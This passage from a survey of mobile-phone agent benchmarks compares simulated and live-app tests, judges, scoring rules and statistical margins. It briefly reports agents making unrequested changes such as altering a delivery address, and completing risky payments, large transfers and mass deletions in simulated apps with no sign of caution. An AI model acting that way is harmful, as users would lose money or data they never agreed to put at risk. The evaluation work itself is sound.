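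Each task is a template with blanks, such as sending a given text message to a given phone number. The program fills in the blanks at random. After the run, it searches the phone's message database for that text and number, so the same check works for any values. For a few tasks, such as setting a timer, it checks the elements on the screen instead.

The random values can change the result considerably. With three different sets of values, the same agent completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks. Rawles and colleagues also gave it 20 attempts at each of several tasks. With one fixed set of values, it never added an expense or edited a note successfully, but it succeeded fairly often when the values varied. A live test with a single version of each task could miss this variation. But *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that no program checks in advance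 that every combination of random values produces a task that is possible and not trivial.

The best agent in the original study completed 30.6% of the tasks, and people completed 80.0%. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured completion rates of 85.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 78.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini completed 95.1% of the easy tasks, 80.6% of the medium ones and 63.2% of the hard ones.

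AndroidWorld can reset everything because Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and store their data on the phone. That rules out ordinary accounts with shops, airlines and delivery companies. *MobileWorld* (2025) partly addresses this by using stand-ins for commercial services, such as Mattermost for workplace chat and Mastodon for social posts. Zhu and colleagues reused both apps in their own test. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that MobileWorld has 201 tasks in 20 apps and that its checks query the apps' databases.

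### Copies of commercial apps

Coding agents now let researchers copy the commercial apps themselves with little work. Wu and colleagues spent three to four person-days on a typical everyday app in MobileGym, and about 60 person-days on all 28 apps. The table compares three sets of copies from 2026.

| | AppSim-Bench | MobileGym | PhoneWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 17 | 28, of which 16 are system apps | 34 |
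| Test tasks | 557 | 256 | 120 |
| Examples of copied apps | WhatsApp, Amazon, Uber Eats | WeChat, Alipay, eBay | Bilibili, rednote, Meituan Waimai |
| Where the copies run | Android | Web browser | Android |
| Best agent tested | Claude Opus 4.7, 50.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.8% | Claude Opus 4.8, 94.2% |

Feng and colleagues based AppSim-Bench's tasks on what 15 volunteers did with their phones. About half the tasks take a person five steps or fewer, and agents are allowed up to 50 steps per task. None of the 19 agents tested completed much more than half of the tasks, and all 19 failed the same 159 (28.6%).

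Long tasks were much harder than short ones. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 58.9% of the tasks that take a person at most five steps, but 28.2% of those that take at least 11. Agents also did badly when they had to apply a numerical limit while choosing, such as the cable errand's requirement of a rating above 4.5. The best result on these tasks was 42.9%. Misreading the screen doesn't seem to cause these failures, because an audit of 1,287 steps in one app found only one such error.

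Feng and colleagues also tested how realistic the copies look. Seven people saw matching screenshots from a real app and its copy, and had to pick the real one or say they couldn't decide. They were undecided in 46.3% of 510 judgments. When they chose, they mistook the copy for the real app 19.0% of the time. With sequences of screens, they were undecided less often (35.7%) and chose the copy less often (15.2%). The copies are therefore hard to tell from the originals at a glance, but people who chose were usually right.

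The bigger differences are in what the copies can do. AppSim-Bench leaves out functions that its tasks don't need, along with live feeds, personal recommendations, slow connections and the long history of a real account. An agent that makes a mistake in the real WhatsApp can end up on many screens that don't exist in the copy. Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing pages account for at most 4.28% of the measured success.

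MobileGym stores the complete state of the phone and its apps in a structured text format called JSON, so a program can save, restore or duplicate it quickly. The program can also find damage that nobody thought to look for. It compares the state before the run, *s*_start, with the state after it, *s*_end, and removes the changes that the task allows:

unexpected changes = differences(*s*_start, *s*_end) − allowed changes

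On the cable errand, this would reveal an agent that put the right cables in the cart but also changed the delivery address. The nine agents tested made unexpected changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of their runs. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus had fairly similar success rates, at 52.0% and 45.7%, but Qwen made unexpected changes three times as often. A judge of a live run would miss any change that never appeared on the screen.

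For MobileGym, Wu and colleagues copied the main functions of each app but not the company's servers, so it has no fraud checks, sudden delays or changing recommendations unless a tester adds them. It can display adverts and pop-ups, but Wu and colleagues left experiments with them for later. *OpenMobile-2* extends the same platform with 35 more detailed copies, which people repeatedly compared with the live apps. The new copies offer 1.48 times as many actions as MobileGym's 12 everyday apps, and 1.91 times as many links between pages.

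PhoneWorld's developers at Tencent started from recordings of people's use of real apps. A model sorted the screens of each app into about 25 to 30 types of page, such as search or profile pages. A program then calculated how often each type *p* appeared:

*f*(*p*) = visits to pages of type *p* / all page visits

It also counted how often people moved from one type to another. A coding agent built the most visited pages first, tested the app and fixed its own mistakes. People did the final check.

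Liu and colleagues compared four of the copies with 963 recordings from the originals, weighting each page by how often people visited it. The copies could display 97.7% of what people had visited, and an agent could reach 92.4%, but the functions worked for only 73.0%, and for only 51.0% in one app. Weighting by visits suits common errands, but it gives little weight to pages people seldom need, such as one for claiming a refund.

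### Training in simulation and testing on a phone

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general-purpose model, on MobileGym's 160 training tasks. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task eight times and learns from the better attempts. Ten rounds of training raised its success rate on the 256 test tasks from 9.4% to 22.2%.

Running every test task on a phone would have been slow, so the researchers first sorted the tasks by their results in simulation. The model had attempted each task four times before training and four times after.

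| Successes in simulation, out of four attempts | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At most one before training, at least three after | 26 |
| At least three both before and after | 21 |
| Other combinations | 20 |
| At least three before, at most one after | 0 |
| At most one both before and after | 189 |

They then removed eight of the 67 tasks in the first three rows because they couldn't run them safely or reproduce them on a real phone. The agent attempted the remaining 59 once before training and once after, using the real apps on a Redmi phone. A model judged the runs, and people checked all 118 verdicts and corrected 12.

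| The same 59 tasks | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apps | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |

The gain on the phone was 95.1% of the gain in the simulated apps (40.7 versus 42.8). This is good evidence that the model learned something useful, because the real apps had different layouts, contacts and content. In one task, the model had to publish a post in a Reddit community that required a label, which hadn't come up in training. Before training, the model tapped the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. After training, it detected the asterisk beside the label field, picked a label and published the post.

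But the 95.1% success rate is for tasks that Wu and colleagues selected because the model could do them in simulation at least some of the time. On the phone, the model completed 24 more of the 59 tasks after training. If its results on the 189 tasks in the last row didn't change, that is a gain of about 10 percentage points over all 248, which better indicates how much training helped overall.

Wu and colleagues ran 15 of those 189 tasks on the phone, and the model failed all of them both before and after training. With so few tasks tested, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 18%, or 34 of the 189 tasks, at either point, so training could have caused a sizeable gain or loss on the phone that the sample missed.

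The figure is also imprecise because each task was run on the phone only once before training and once after. Chance could easily move the gain by 12 points in either direction, so the share retained could be anywhere from about two-thirds to well over 100%. Wu and colleagues reasonably describe the experiment as proof that such transfer is possible, not as a comprehensive study.

In *PhoneBuddy*, Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice in simulated apps adds anything to practice on real ones. They first trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on recorded steps from both settings. One version then practised only on real phones, while another split the same number of training rounds equally between real phones and simulated apps in PhoneWorld. People judged each version on 150 tasks on real phones.

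| Tasks completed | After the shared first stage | Real-phone practice | Mixed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single app, of 50 | 17 | 27 | 31 |
| Several apps, of 50 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Mini-apps inside WeChat, of 50 | 27 | 24 | 28 |
| All 150 | 55 (36.7%) | 61 (40.7%) | 68 (45.3%) |

Mixed practice did best overall, but it beat real-phone practice by only seven tasks, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that replacing half the real-phone practice with simulated practice did no visible harm, which matters because simulated runs are much cheaper. Results on tasks that span several apps did not improve, plausibly because PhoneWorld's tasks mostly involve a single app.

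Some of the benefit of the simulated apps may also have come from more accurate rewards rather than from anything the agent learned about the apps. On real phones, a model judged whether each practice run had succeeded, whereas PhoneWorld used state checks.

Tang and colleagues also tested all three versions on AndroidWorld, where success rose from 60.3% after the first stage to 83.2% with mixed practice. The gain was 22.9 points, compared with 8.7 on the real phones, so anyone testing only on AndroidWorld would have greatly overestimated the improvement in real use.

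Training on a wider variety of simulated apps seems to help a model cope with unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues trained models on the same number of PhoneWorld steps, taken from either 5 or 34 apps. The success rate on AndroidWorld was 61.2% with 5 apps and 71.6% with 34. AndroidWorld isn't a live test either, but none of its apps were among PhoneWorld's simulated ones, so the model couldn't have memorised their screens in training.

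### Ranking the same models in both settings

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives scores for ten models on both MobileWorld and Alibaba's live test, MobileWorld-Real. The MobileWorld scores cover the 117 tasks that an agent can do through the screen alone.

| Model | MobileWorld (simulated) | Rank | MobileWorld-Real (live) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | 82.1% | 1 | 92.2% | 1 |
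| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 2 | 88.7% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 3 | 85.4% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 4 | 84.7% | 6 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 35B-A3B | 65.0% | 5 | 87.4% | 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% | 6 | 72.7% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 7 | 86.2% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 8 | 62.6% | 8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 43.9% | 9 | 32.4% | 10 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 17.1% | 10 | 33.0% | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

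*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For these ten models, the squared differences add up to 24, so

*ρ* = 1 − (6 × 24) / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.85.

A correlation of 0.85 is strong, and not much lower than the correlation between two simulated tests. The scores that Liu and colleagues report for 13 agents on PhoneWorld and AndroidWorld have a rank correlation of about 0.92. But the 0.85 is based on only ten models, so the true figure for a wider group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96.

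Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest models, which are at the bottom of both lists. Among the top seven, the correlation is only 0.61. MobileWorld would be a reasonable way to screen out weak models before a live test, but a poor way to choose between two strong ones. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 12 points in simulation but trailed it by 0.8 points on live apps.

Some changes in rank are too small to mean much. The models ranked third to sixth on the live test are within 2.7 points of each other, or about 11 tasks out of 409. Gemini's change is harder to dismiss because it was so far behind in simulation. Qwen-UI-Agent 35B-A3B also moved up two places, perhaps because Alibaba trained it on the same fleet of phones used for the live test. Alibaba did keep the test tasks out of the training data.

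### Why most models scored higher on live apps

Nine of the ten models scored higher on the live test than on the simulated one, and Gemini scored 28 points higher. Only GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored lower. This seems at odds with the report's own warning that models that do well in simulation often fail on real phones.

Judging errors explain little of the difference for the strong models. Given the error rates Alibaba found when people checked its model judge, Gemini's 86.2% would correspond to a true success rate of about 88%. Leaving environment errors out of the live scores raises them somewhat. These errors made up 4.4% of the runs that people checked. If Gemini had them equally often, counting them as failures would lower its score to about 82%, which is still 24 points above its MobileWorld score.

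The most likely explanation is that MobileWorld has harder tasks. Alibaba's researchers describe its tasks as long and spread across several apps, and they left some difficult tasks out of the live test because they couldn't restore the accounts. On MobileWorld-Real, an agent can also ask for missing details or hand a step to a person.

Tang and colleagues at Tencent found the opposite when they tested seven models on AndroidWorld and on their own 150 real-phone tasks. Every model scored 24 to 38 points lower on the real phones. The models' ranking again held up fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.90. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores show that the label "live" is a poor guide to a test's difficulty.

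| Test | Apps | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Open-source and system apps | 80.2% |
| MobileGym | Simulated | 58.8% |
| MobileWorld | Stand-ins and system apps | 58.1% |
| AppSim-Bench | Simulated | 49.6% |
| MobileWorld-Real | Live | 86.2% |
| Tencent's real-phone tasks | Live | 52.0% |

The two live scores are 34 points apart, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest of the other four. The tests differ in their tasks, the instructions given to the model, the step limits and the judges, all of which could affect the scores. Researchers therefore can't estimate the effect of moving from simulated to live apps by subtracting one of these scores from another. They would need to run the same tasks in an app and its copy, as Wu and colleagues did with their 59.

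Results from one live test may not carry over to another either. On Tencent's tasks, the company's own small model, PhoneBuddy-4B, came within 7 points of Gemini. In Alibaba's report, the same model scored 53.5% on MobileWorld-Real, almost 33 points behind Gemini.

### What each setting can test

Testing in simulation is much faster. Wu and colleagues ran all 256 MobileGym tasks at once on a single server in about six minutes, while a full AndroidDaily test could take up to 233 hours on one phone. A developer can therefore repeat every simulated task many times and detect small improvements that random variation would hide in a single live run.

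Simulated apps also allow tests that would be reckless on a real account. MobileGym has seven payment tasks, such as transferring money, linking a card or renewing a subscription. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 64.3% of attempts at these, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro in none. Another seven tasks involve large transfers, mass deletions and other risky changes, and Gemini completed 71.4% of those. Wu and colleagues found no sign that any model refused out of caution. A live test that stops at checkout would not reveal the failures or the lack of caution.

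Researchers can use a simulated copy to test agents on an app whose live version blocks them. MobileGym includes copies of WeChat and Alipay, for example, so a researcher can test whether an agent understands their menus without triggering the live apps' security controls. The results don't show whether the live app would block the agent.

The strongest argument for testing on live apps is that simulated apps leave out things that affect success. Feng and colleagues accept that AppSim-Bench lacks network delays and changing content, but they consider these largely separate from an agent's ability to make the required change. That is reasonable when testing whether an agent can apply a price limit, for example, but less convincing when predicting success in everyday use. In MobileBench-OL, adding disturbances reversed the ranking of M3A and Qwen2.5-VL, so anyone relying on a test without disturbances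 would choose the wrong agent of the two for a phone full of pop-ups.

A simulated shop can test whether an agent picks the right address and card when paying, but if the shop always responds promptly, it can't test whether the agent would pay twice on a slow connection.

Live apps also cover more of what people use. At three to four person-days each, copying the 94 apps in AndroidDaily would take roughly 280 to 380 person-days, and the developers would have to keep updating the copies as the originals changed. An out-of-date copy still gives repeatable scores, so the tester couldn't tell from the results that the real app had changed.

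Testers could narrow the gap by adding realistic delays, adverts and expired logins to simulated apps. MobileGym's design allows this, and testers could then give every agent the same disturbance at the same moment, which is impossible on a live app. But to choose realistic disturbances, they would need to know how often each kind occurs in real use, and only recordings from live apps can provide that.

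## Why do reports on the same live test disagree, and how good are agents now?

In May 2026, Sui and colleagues reported that the best of twelve agents completed 62.0% of the tasks in AndroidDaily, while GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think completed 21.6%. Two months later, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reported scores on the same test of 97.5% for Alibaba's new agent and 60.9% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct. The lowest score in Alibaba's table was slightly below the 62.0% that the best agent scored in May.

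No model appears in both tables, but four families do.

| Family | StepFun's table, May | Alibaba's table, July | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 21.6% (Think) | 60.9% (Instruct) | 39 points |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 22.9% (8B) | 61.7% (30B-A3B) | 39 points |
| Gemini Pro | 58.6% (version 3) | 93.8% (version 3.1) | 35 points |
| Seed Pro | 45.4% (version 2.0) | 95.2% (version 2.1) | 50 points |

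Most of the gap probably comes from something that affected all of Alibaba's runs, because its rivals' models also scored at least 35 points higher in them than related models had in May. Alibaba's agent might be better, or Alibaba might have tuned it to the test, but neither would explain the rivals' higher scores.

### Possible causes of the AndroidDaily gap

Newer models explain part of the difference. Seed is the best case for checking this because the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* also lists both versions on MobileWorld, which uses state checks to decide whether a task succeeded. Seed 2.0 completed 63.2% of tasks there and Seed 2.1 completed 73.2%, a gain of 10 points, compared with 50 on AndroidDaily. The two GUI-Owl models are the same size and generation, and differ mainly in whether they reason at length before acting.

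The task set has changed before. AndroidDaily had 235 live tasks when StepFun introduced it in the *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), and 139 of them involved transport or shopping. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 56.6% of the tasks and Step-GUI-8B completed 52.5%. The newer version has 350 tasks, including 61 in the editing apps CapCut and Meitu, and the same two models scored 42.3% and 29.1% on it. StepFun also changed the judge, so these scores don't show how much harder the new tasks are. Alibaba cites the paper on the 350-task version and says it follows official task sets, so the older tasks probably don't explain the disagreement.

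Longer runs wouldn't explain much of the difference either. Alibaba says it kept each test's own limits, which for AndroidDaily are 60 steps and 40 minutes. On MobileWorld, doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps raised the success rates of both Qwen-UI-Agent models by only 3.4 points. The time limit is very unlikely to have held back UI-Venus-1.5-8B in StepFun's test, because at 4 seconds per step, 60 steps take about 4 minutes of model time.

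The apps will have changed between the two tests, but two months of app updates made little difference to MobileBench-OL's results. The accounts are harder to compare. StepFun prepared each phone before a session, while Alibaba's scheduler could also move a task to another phone. Alibaba's agents may therefore have met fewer expired logins and frozen screens, but neither company measured this.

AutoJudge produced Alibaba's 97.5% on AndroidDaily. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* says in its limitations section that AutoJudge assessed the real-device runs of Qwen-UI-Agent and ten other models. AndroidDaily is one of the report's two real-device tests, and the results table for both lists exactly ten other models. A reader could easily assume that the judge was GRADE, because the report also says it follows each test's primary scoring method unless otherwise stated, and GRADE is the primary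 method for AndroidDaily.

The error rates the two companies measured for their judges don't explain the gap. If an agent scores 21.6% with GRADE, those rates imply a true success rate of about 12% and an AutoJudge score of about 20%. But each company measured its judge's errors against its own standard of success. Alibaba passed runs that its annotators called either "perfect" or "fair enough". GRADE also has a written guideline for each task, while AutoJudge applies the same general criteria to every task. A meal order with an unrequested dessert might be fair enough for Alibaba but break one of StepFun's guidelines.

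A more lenient standard would raise every model's score, which fits the pattern in the table. People were also more lenient when they judged AndroidDaily runs without guidelines. Measuring the effect would require both judges to score the same recordings. StepFun released its tasks, guidelines and evaluation code but not its recordings, so outsiders can't rejudge the May runs.

Another possible cause is the program around the model, which controls what the model sees and remembers. Zhu and colleagues varied this program but used the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, and the same 300 tasks in apps that they ran themselves.

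| What the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Last two screenshots, without its earlier reasoning | 41.7% |
| Last screenshot and its earlier reasoning | 43.3% |
| Last two screenshots and its earlier reasoning | 49.3% |
| Last eight screenshots and its earlier reasoning | 52.0% |
| Last screenshot, its earlier reasoning, and a running list of requirements and progress | 53.7% |

State checks scored all the set-ups, and the best and worst were 12 points apart. The instructions for acting as an agent can even affect what a model recognises. Sui and colleagues describe a model that tapped a dish of scrambled eggs with tomato while looking for pizza. When they showed it the same screen and asked an ordinary question about it, it correctly answered that there was no pizza.

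Scores also disagree on simulated apps, where no model judge or live content is involved. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reran several published agents on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. FinalRun had a reported success rate of 97.4% but completed 71.6% of the tasks in the rerun. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had a reported rate of 54.3% but completed 48.3% on an ordinary emulator and 23.3% when the emulated phone ran in Docker, which packages software with everything it needs. The larger gaps are about as wide as some on AndroidDaily.

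*Coati* similarly reports that several agents with published AndroidWorld scores of around 90% did much worse when its developers tested them all with the same step limit and the same way of controlling the phone. The developers attribute the gap to these choices, not to the underlying model.

One row in Alibaba's table may not be a live result. It lists GELab-Zero-4B-preview, a small StepFun model, at 73.4% on AndroidDaily. StepFun's *Local-Deployable GELab-Zero-4B Masters Android Apps* reports the same 73.4% for the model, but on a different part of AndroidDaily, one that compares 3,146 single actions with recorded ones. On Alibaba's live test, the model completed only 31.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than GUI-Owl, yet on AndroidDaily it leads GUI-Owl by more than 12 points. Alibaba probably copied the model's accuracy on single actions into a column of success rates, though the match could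 be a coincidence.

Even StepFun's own scores on those recorded actions differ. The GELab-Zero page reports a score of 47.0% for UI-TARS-1.5, while the *Step-GUI Technical Report* reports 67.7%, both for a set of 3,146 actions. Recorded screens don't change by themselves, so StepFun must have altered the prompts, the scoring rules or the set.

The documents therefore identify AndroidDaily's second judge but not the cause of the gap. A looser standard of success is the most likely major cause, and different set-ups and better-maintained phones may also contribute. Nobody has published a test that measures how much each one matters.

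### Spoiled runs and the denominator

The success rate also depends on what testers do with environment errors. Suppose an agent makes 400 runs, with 300 passes, 50 failures and 50 environment errors. If the errors count as failures, the success rate is

300 / 400 = 75%.

If the tester leaves them out, it is

300 / (300 + 50) = 85.7%.

The agent did the same work in both cases. If it had finished the 50 spoiled runs, it would have completed between 300 and 350 of the 400 tasks, a success rate of 75% to 87.5%. Leaving out the spoiled runs gives a rate close to the top of that range. That rate is a fair estimate if errors strike at random, but long tasks give a connection more time to fail, so leaving out spoiled runs can remove some of the hardest tasks.

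Scores also depend on how the tester labels each run. In the verdicts that people checked for the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, AutoJudge had labelled 25 runs as environment errors, but five were the agent's own failures and one was a success. The five mislabelled failures would be left out of the score.

Alibaba's researchers say they left environment errors out of the MobileWorld-Real success rate, but don't say whether they did the same for AndroidDaily. They seem to have done something similar there, because a single complete run of the 350 tasks can't produce the reported 97.5%. Passing 341 tasks would give 97.4%, and passing 342 would give 97.7%. Eight of the twelve AndroidDaily scores in Alibaba's table have this problem. Leaving out a different number of spoiled runs for each model would explain it, and so would averaging several runs.

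In StepFun's table, ten of the twelve scores correspond to a whole number of passes out of 350. The other two, both for GUI-Owl models, fit a total of 347.

But this difference can't account for much of the gap. Excluding spoiled runs would raise GUI-Owl's score from 21.6% to 60.9% only if almost two-thirds of its runs were environment errors. Environment errors made up 4.4% of the runs that Alibaba's annotators checked. At that rate, the score would rise only to 22.6%.

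A tester can avoid most of the problem by repeating each spoiled run until it gets a usable one, or by publishing all three counts. *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (2026), a study of agents that reuse recorded actions, at least states its rule clearly. It counts failed actions, runs that reach the limit and runs that a person stops for safety as failures, and keeps setup problems separate.

Giving the agent extra attempts at every failed task is much more generous. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* reports some results with up to three attempts per task, to reduce the effect of crashes and CAPTCHAs. On AndroidWorld, this raised Step-GUI-8B's score from 67.7% to 80.2%. Some of the extra successes may have followed crashes, but others came from retries after the agent's own mistakes.

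### How far chance can move a score

Chance would affect the results even if every tester used the same judge and counted runs in the same way. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of *N* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*).

For Gemini 3 Flash, with 62% of AndroidDaily's 350 tasks, this is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 350) ≈ 0.051,

or about five points either way, before any allowance for the judge's mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro's 58.6% falls well inside that range.

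The difference between two scores has a wider margin of error than either score, because both are uncertain. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, Flash's 3.4-point lead has a margin of error of about 7 points, so Pro could easily be the better model.

A paired comparison uses the data better, because both models attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both completed or both failed don't help to separate them. What counts is *b*, the number that only Flash completed, and *c*, the number that only Pro completed. The difference and its approximate margin are

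difference = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

margin = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*

Flash passed 217 tasks and Pro passed 205, so *b* − *c* is 12. Sui and colleagues don't give *b* and *c* separately. If the models had different results on 100 tasks, *b* would be 56 and *c* would be 44, and Flash's 3.4-point lead would have a margin of 5.6 points. The lead would exceed the margin only if the models differed on about 36 tasks or fewer. That is unlikely for two different models, since the repeated desktop runs described earlier suggest that even a single model's results change between runs on 8% to 14% of tasks, which would be 28 to 49 of the 350 here.

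Flash's lead appears to come from the 74 tasks that use several apps, of which Flash passed 44 and Pro passed 31. On the 276 tasks that use a single app, Flash passed 173 and Pro passed 174. The tasks that use several apps tend to be long, and Pro, which is slower, often ran out of time. If the time limit had been an hour instead of 40 minutes, the two might have tied or Pro might have led.

Repeating the whole test reduces one kind of chance, the luck of a single run. If two runs of the same agent disagree on a share *D* of tasks, and the tester averages *k* runs, the margin from this luck alone is about

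1.96 × √(*D* / (2*kN*)).

With *D* between 8% and 14%, one run of AndroidDaily has a margin of 2 to 3 points, and the average of four runs has half that. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) averages four runs for this reason. Repeated runs take a lot of phone time, and they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from using only 350 tasks to represent everything people do on their phones.

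Testers who repeat runs also have to say how they combine the results. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing each task, independently every time. Over three runs, its average score would be 80%. If a task counts as completed when any of the three runs succeeds, the score would be 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). If all three must succeed, it would be 51.2% (0.8³). *Coati* reports this last measure alongside the average, and it is the closest of the three to what a user wants from an assistant that reorders the same groceries every week.

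### Where agents stand at the end of 2026

The best agents now complete most everyday errands in popular Chinese apps. On MobileWorld-Real, Alibaba's own agent leads with 92.2%, and the best models from four other companies score above 84%. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* classes nearly half of the tasks as hard. Alibaba's lead of 3.5 points over ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro is within the margin of error, which is about 4 points for 409 tasks if the two agents' results are treated as separate samples, so the order at the top is uncertain.

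AndroidDaily no longer separates the best models, at least as Alibaba scores it. AutoJudge marks a few successful runs as failures, so even a perfect agent would score only about 97% on average. Scores of 97.5%, 95.2% and 93.8% are too close to that level to show which agent is better.

Xiaomi has its own test on physical phones, RealMobile. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 85% of the RealMobile tasks, close to its 86.2% on MobileWorld-Real. Seed 2.0 Pro completed 80%, and Xiaomi's own model completed 72.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 33% and its successor, Opus 4.7, completed 60%, so a score can be out of date as soon as the next version is released.

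Agents score lower in other tests on real phones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 52.0% on Tencent's tasks. Tang and colleagues describe long errands across several apps as an open challenge. *HyMobileAgent* (2026), whose team overlaps with Tang's, reports that its own model completed 42.0% of a different set of tasks in Chinese apps on physical phones. A success rate of about 85% is therefore realistic for some sets of errands but not all.

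No agent can yet complete the hardest tasks. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues published GMA, a test of general mobile assistants with 300 tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each run can last up to 150 steps. GMA doesn't measure how agents handle live content, but its results don't depend on a model judge.

| Level | Tasks | Best success rate | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 73 | 93.2% | Qwen3.8-Max |
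| Several operations, usually in one app | 129 | 70.5% | Qwen3.8-Max |
| Information carried from one app to another | 78 | 52.6% | Qwen3.8-Max |
| Realistic errands across four to seven apps | 20 | 20.0% | Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro |

Qwen3.8-Max had the best overall success rate, 67.3%. Four of the eight models completed none of the realistic errands. In one of these errands, the agent has to work out from a group poll what kind of product to buy, find the budget in an email, compare products in a shop and put the delivery in a calendar.

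The best result at that level is four tasks out of 20, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Agents often completed part of a task. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 45.3% of the parts of a realistic errand, but it finished only 15% of the errands. GMA requires text in an exact format, so an agent can fail with an answer that a person would accept.

Gong and Cai report even lower scores in *VenusBench-Mobile*. Their best agent, which combines Gemini 3 Pro with the specialised model UI-Venus-72B, completed 36.9% of tasks, and the average across agents was 16.4%. On the group of tasks where the agent has to deal with a changing state, the average was 2.0%. The tests used models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which their makers have since replaced, so the results are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what agents can do now.

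Tasks also get harder with more constraints. On AndroidDaily, Sui and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash completed 69.4% of tasks with at most two constraints and 58.0% of those with three or more.

Failures on live apps are often ordinary. Alibaba's researchers reviewed the failed runs of Qwen 3.7 Plus, a general-purpose model, on both of their real-device tests and sorted the failures by main cause.

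| Main cause of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Misreading the screen, such as taking a suggested search for typed text | 24.7% |
| Not finding a function deep in the app's menus | 19.5% |
| Adverts, paywalls, CAPTCHAs and blank pages | 18.2% |
| Repeating an action that doesn't work | 14.3% |
| Overshooting on date pickers, sliders and scroll wheels | 9.1% |
| Forgetting which parts of the task are done | 6.5% |
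| Other causes, such as stopping too early | 7.7% |

According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, these problems come largely from training on simulated apps, where a tester can set a date by typing it and adverts seldom appear. That explanation supports Alibaba's decision to train on real phones, but the review covers only one model and doesn't compare it with an otherwise identical one trained on real phones.

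### Who runs the tests, and on which apps

Most of these figures come from companies that develop agents. StepFun, Alibaba and Xiaomi each built a live test and entered their own models in it. Tencent's researchers did the same with their 150 tasks. Tsinghua University developed GMA with Alibaba, and VenusBench-Mobile with Ant Group, which develops UI-Venus.

The companies don't always win their own tests. StepFun's best model scored 29.7% on AndroidDaily in May, less than half of Gemini 3 Flash's score, and Xiaomi's model finished behind two rivals. Alibaba's models came first on MobileWorld-Real, its version of AndroidDaily, and GMA. They may well be the best, since Qwen-UI-Agent also leads under MobileWorld's state checks. But a company can favor its own model without being dishonest, because it chooses tasks like those it trains for and knows which settings suit its model. Keeping the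 test tasks out of the training data, as Alibaba did, doesn't remove these advantages.

An independent laboratory could remove much of the doubt by running all the agents on the same phones in the same week, using one judge to score them, and having people check each agent's runs. It would still need the developers' help with settings, and permission from companies whose apps don't allow agents.

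Most of the evidence also comes from Android phones and Chinese apps. MobileWorld-Real and the test in *HyMobileAgent* were both designed for the Chinese market. AndroidDaily includes tasks in English, but Chinese companies make the four apps with the most tasks. Apple's UINavBench, which uses iPhones, is an exception.

Results on Chinese apps may not carry over to apps used elsewhere. On the simulated apps of Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 60.1% of the tasks in Chinese apps, and its overall score of 50.3% implies about 40% in English ones. The tasks differ, so language may not be the reason. Still, a score of 92% on Chinese apps is less useful to someone who wants an agent for Gmail, Uber and Amazon than to someone who shops on Taobao.
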